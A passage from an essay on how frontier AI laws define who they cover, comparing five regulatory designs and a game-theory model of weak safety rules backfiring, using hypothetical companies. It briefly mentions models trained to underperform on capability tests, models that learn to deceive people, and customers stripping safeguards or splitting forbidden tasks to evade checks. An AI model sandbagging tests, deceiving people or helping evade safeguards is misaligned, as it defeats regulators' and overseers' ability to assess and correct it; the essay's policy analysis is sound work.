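Maldonado wants the definition to change as the most advanced models improve, and to cover relatively few models. But a dangerous ability remains dangerous when better models appear. Suppose ten models can write code that would shut down a hospital, and two years later 200 can. A definition based on the most advanced models would exclude most of the 200, while one based on the ability would cover them all and no longer be narrow. Maldonado doesn't say which she would choose.

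Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. They argue that this would be especially harmful now because the public gets most of its information about these risks from developers. They add that researchers still disagree about how to measure traits such as deceptiveness, and that such traits may first appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer could also train its model to do badly on capability tests.

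Lawmakers could partly address this by requiring outside testing of models above a low compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Testers would need to account for tools and heavy inference, because Kestrel's model might look harmless on a single attempt but not after 10,000. Developers could no longer avoid finding an ability by choosing not to test for it, though they could still try to hide it from the testers. Many developers would also have to pay for tests that found nothing.

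Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a narrower capability trigger for developers whose systems clearly show highly dangerous abilities. Even then, they advise caution because people disagree about what would count as evidence.

### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the developer rather than on a model's compute. Their sample legal text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

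They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be, and a rule that covers each model separately could fail to address that risk.

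Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American regulators supervise largely as companies. Drug regulators approve individual products, which makes sense because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. But a safe financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank behind it fails. An AI service is more like the financial product, because its developer keeps changing it and has to keep defending it against new attacks.

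A company-based rule also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Harrow would no longer have to judge whether extra inference makes a model a "substantially modified version". Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions likely to make its systems much more capable or more dangerous. Such a rule could cover Harrow's inference scaling, scaffolds and internal agents.

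The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to split the company. If Harrow spent $1.6 billion a year on research, it could divide the work between two companies that each spent $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law can already treat related companies as one, as the common-control tests in banking do. They also expect such a scheme to be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

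Companies like Kestrel are a bigger problem for this design. At the price Erben and colleagues estimated, Kestrel's training run cost about $3.5 million, so it could build a dangerous service without coming near $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap. They think company-based rules will still be necessary if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but may not be adequate, and they say they have no very good answer for what those rules would miss.

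A training run triggers the state laws, but some of the duties they impose already concern how the company operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

### Controlling access to dangerous functions

A law could also attach duties to a transaction. Giving or receiving access to a listed function, such as writing working attack code or designing a pathogen, would trigger them. The supplier would have to check the customer, and the customer would have to disclose its owners and how it intended to use the function.

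*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests some duties of this kind for developers that let customers modify their models. A developer might have to vet customers before allowing certain changes, watch for fine-tuning on material about weapons, and cut off anyone who removed the safeguards. It might also have to refuse customers that had broken the rules with another developer's model, which would require a central register of offenders.

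The best argument for an access rule is that it covers dangerous uses wherever the computation takes place. Kestrel would have to check its customers even though its model is small, and Calder would have to disclose its parent company. The dental practice could keep paying its bills without having to prove anything, because bookkeeping would not be on the list of covered uses.

Customers and suppliers could both get around it. Calder could ask a vetted company to send requests on its behalf, or divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Kestrel could call its service "code review". The law could forbid resale, judge a customer by its ultimate parent company as the American chip rules do, and define each function by what a system produces in a test instead of what its seller calls it. Divided tasks would still be difficult to police, especially if the customer used several providers.

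Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because no supplier can check each user once the weights are published. Lawmakers could treat publication as giving everyone access, but that would effectively ban publishing any model with a listed function. Researchers who study open models would lose access along with criminals, and a foreign developer might publish a similar model anyway.

### Duties on downstream developers

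The fifth design would divide duties among the companies in the supply chain according to what each can control. In the freight example, Tidewell and Brill, as well as Harrow, would have had duties.

Williams and colleagues focus on downstream developers that modify a model by fine-tuning it or adding a scaffold. They compare three approaches: regulating downstream developers directly, making the original developer manage the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and negligence law. Each has a weakness. Downstream developers may know too little about a model to judge how they have changed it, and some accidentally weaken its safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. The original developer can't foresee every modification. Victims can bring a negligence claim only after they have been harmed, and they may have trouble proving which company caused the harm.

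They recommend starting with guidance and with duties on the original developer. If harm continues, regulators could place duties on some downstream developers, using a test like this:

1. Do the frontier rules already cover the original model? If not, the downstream developer has no duties.
2. Did the downstream developer knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards? If so, it has duties.
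3. If it didn't, does it have another reason to think the change could have created an unacceptable risk? Examples are a warning from the original developer, a large gain on dangerous tasks, or fine-tuning with a lot of compute, perhaps 10% of the threshold for the original developer.

A company that met the test would have to register and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

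Tidewell's bookkeeping agent would probably stay outside the rule. The rule would cover Tidewell if the company fine-tuned Harrow-3 to stop refusing requests for attack code. But the test would never cover a company that modified Kestrel's model, because the original is below the threshold. It could also miss someone who removed safeguards without realising it.

If only the original developer has duties, Harrow could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the rules forbid Harrow itself to use. Williams and colleagues describe this form of arbitrage and suggest holding whoever has economic control of the work responsible, even if another company carries it out. Contracts create a similar problem, since Harrow could use its terms of service to make Tidewell pay for any harm. Lawmakers could let companies decide by contract who pays but fix each company's safety duties by law.

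There is little evidence that downstream developers need rules of their own. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of a modification causing concrete harm, though they note that cause is hard to prove and that journalists seldom report whether anyone had modified the model. The 2026 break-ins don't add to this evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running those agents themselves.

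### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to show how a mild rule that applied only to companies like Tidewell could backfire.

The game has two kinds of player. A generalist, like Harrow, builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, like Tidewell, adapts it for a particular use. Each decides how much to invest in performance and in safety. The specialist builds on the generalist's work and can't reduce the model's performance or safety. A regulator moves first by announcing a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue, the generalist invests, and the specialist invests last. If either walks away, both earn nothing.

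The simplest version leaves out performance. Safety is a single number, and the product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety. With an equal split, the profits are:

**Harrow's profit = ½ × final safety − (Harrow's safety work)²**

**Tidewell's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety Tidewell adds)²**

Because cost rises with the square of safety, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Tidewell earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25, where the next bit of safety would cost as much as it earned. Harrow stops at 0.25 for the same reason. The finished product has a safety of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.188.

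Now the regulator requires Tidewell's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.5. Harrow knows that Tidewell must meet this requirement whatever Harrow does. If Harrow does no safety work, it pays nothing and still gets half of the revenue, so its profit rises to 0.245. Tidewell has to do all the work and earns only 0.005, but that is better than walking away. The rule therefore reduces the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

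| Minimum for Harrow | Minimum for Tidewell | Harrow's safety work | Tidewell adds | Final safety | Harrow's profit | Tidewell's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
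| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum for Tidewell between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because Harrow earns more by doing its usual share. A minimum above 0.5 can't make the product less safe than it would be without a rule, but Tidewell makes no profit if it has to reach 1.0 and Harrow has no minimum.

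A minimum of 0.25 for Harrow, which it was already meeting, is enough to prevent the backfiring. Stricter rules on both companies can leave both better off. With minimums of 0.5 and 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies couldn't have reached this result through an informal agreement, because each would have gained by doing less than it had agreed. The rule makes each company's commitment credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

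Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple game, for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. In their version of the 0.49 example, the companies renegotiate the split after they learn of the rule. Harrow ends up with about 88% of the revenue and Tidewell makes no profit, but safety still falls to 0.49.

Backfiring also occurred in simulations that added performance and covered almost 50,000 combinations of rules and revenue splits. Further simulations varied the cost of working on performance and safety together. When only the specialist had a minimum, the generalist put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

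These results depend on customers paying more for a safer product. If they didn't, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a minimum couldn't reduce their investment. The results also depend on the specialist being able to replace whatever safety work the generalist leaves out. Tidewell can add approval steps, but it probably can't correct a model that learned during training to deceive people. If Tidewell couldn't meet the minimum without Harrow's help, Harrow would have to do some of the work or lose the sale. Finally, the results depend on everyone obeying the rule and on a regulator being able to measure safety precisely enough to set a minimum. No current frontier law sets one.

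Current frontier laws don't create this problem because they put their duties on the developer of the general-purpose model. The problem is more likely to arise under the EU's high-risk rules, once their safety requirements for the builders of some systems take effect. If a builder uses a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the model's developer usually has to supply information but has no duty under Article 55 to reduce risk. That developer could leave more of the safety work to the builder, if the builder is able to do it.

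### The five designs applied to four companies

The table assumes that Calder and its parent are within reach of the law in question, which may not be true in practice.

| | Harrow: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP model and API | Kestrel: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP model, heavy inference | Tidewell: agents, no training | Calder Singapore: foreign subsidiary buying access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated training threshold, now 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered until the threshold falls below 5 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered |
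| Capability test | Covered if Harrow-3 shows a listed ability | Covered if testers allow thousands of attempts | Covered only if the test applies to finished agents | Not covered |
| Company spending over $1 billion | Covered, including internal agents | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if its whole group spends enough on AI research |
| Access to dangerous functions | Must check who gets them | Must check its own customers | Not covered while its agent only does bookkeeping | Must disclose its parent and purpose |
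| Duties shared along the chain | Tests the model and informs builders | Has the duties of both developer and builder | Limits permissions, keeps logs, reports incidents | Follows the supplier's limits, reports incidents |

Every design would probably cover Harrow, so the choice matters more for the other three. The access rule is the most direct way to cover Kestrel and Calder without also covering an ordinary bookkeeping agent. Only shared duties are certain to cover Tidewell, and whether they should depends on how much harm agents like Tidewell's turn out to do.

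Lawmakers can also combine triggers. If a law covers companies that meet either the spending test or the training threshold, Harrow has to avoid both to escape it. If the law covers only companies that meet both, Harrow needs to avoid only one. The strictest duties in the state laws apply only to developers that exceed both a training compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer can escape them by staying below either.

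### The cost of covering more companies

Most of the organisations that a wider rule would add are harmless. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. If a law made 18,000 such organisations register and keep records, at $10,000 a year each, they would spend $180 million a year. If one in 1,000 was doing something dangerous, that would be $10 million a year for each dangerous organisation, and the regulator would still have to identify them.

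The regulator would have costs too. It would need about 80 full-time staff to spend one working day on each of the 18,000 files. With a team of 18, it could spend a total of 200 working days a year on each of 20 large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider technical expertise the scarcer resource, since few officials could judge whether a change to a model was dangerous. Williams and colleagues expect industry to be short of safety experts as well, which could lower the quality of everyone's assessments.

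A filter like theirs would reduce the number of files. If only 2% of the 18,000 met the test, the regulator would have 360 to examine. But the filter would depend on companies to report themselves, and a company that had deliberately removed a model's safeguards would be the least likely to register.

Small companies would find the rules hardest to afford. Some might leave the market, which would help the largest developers. Rules on the original developer can have the same effect. If Harrow were responsible for whatever customers did to its model, it might forbid all modifications, even by a hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own records.

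Broad rules on use can also cover things nobody meant to regulate. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions, including hiring. It defined these decisions so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Fowlie found that a partial rule sometimes does more good than a full one, which is another reason not to assume that wider coverage is better.

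Surveillance is mainly a drawback of the access rule and of duties that make suppliers responsible for their customers. Williams and colleagues warn that such duties could lead developers to store people's conversations for long periods to prove compliance. A training threshold or a spending test requires much less surveillance, since a regulator can apply it without knowing who the users are.

If very dangerous abilities spread to models that many people can run, even these measures might not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments might then consider strict limits on who may possess or use such models. They warn that these limits would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, which would help no matter who trained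 the attacker's model or how much compute the training used.
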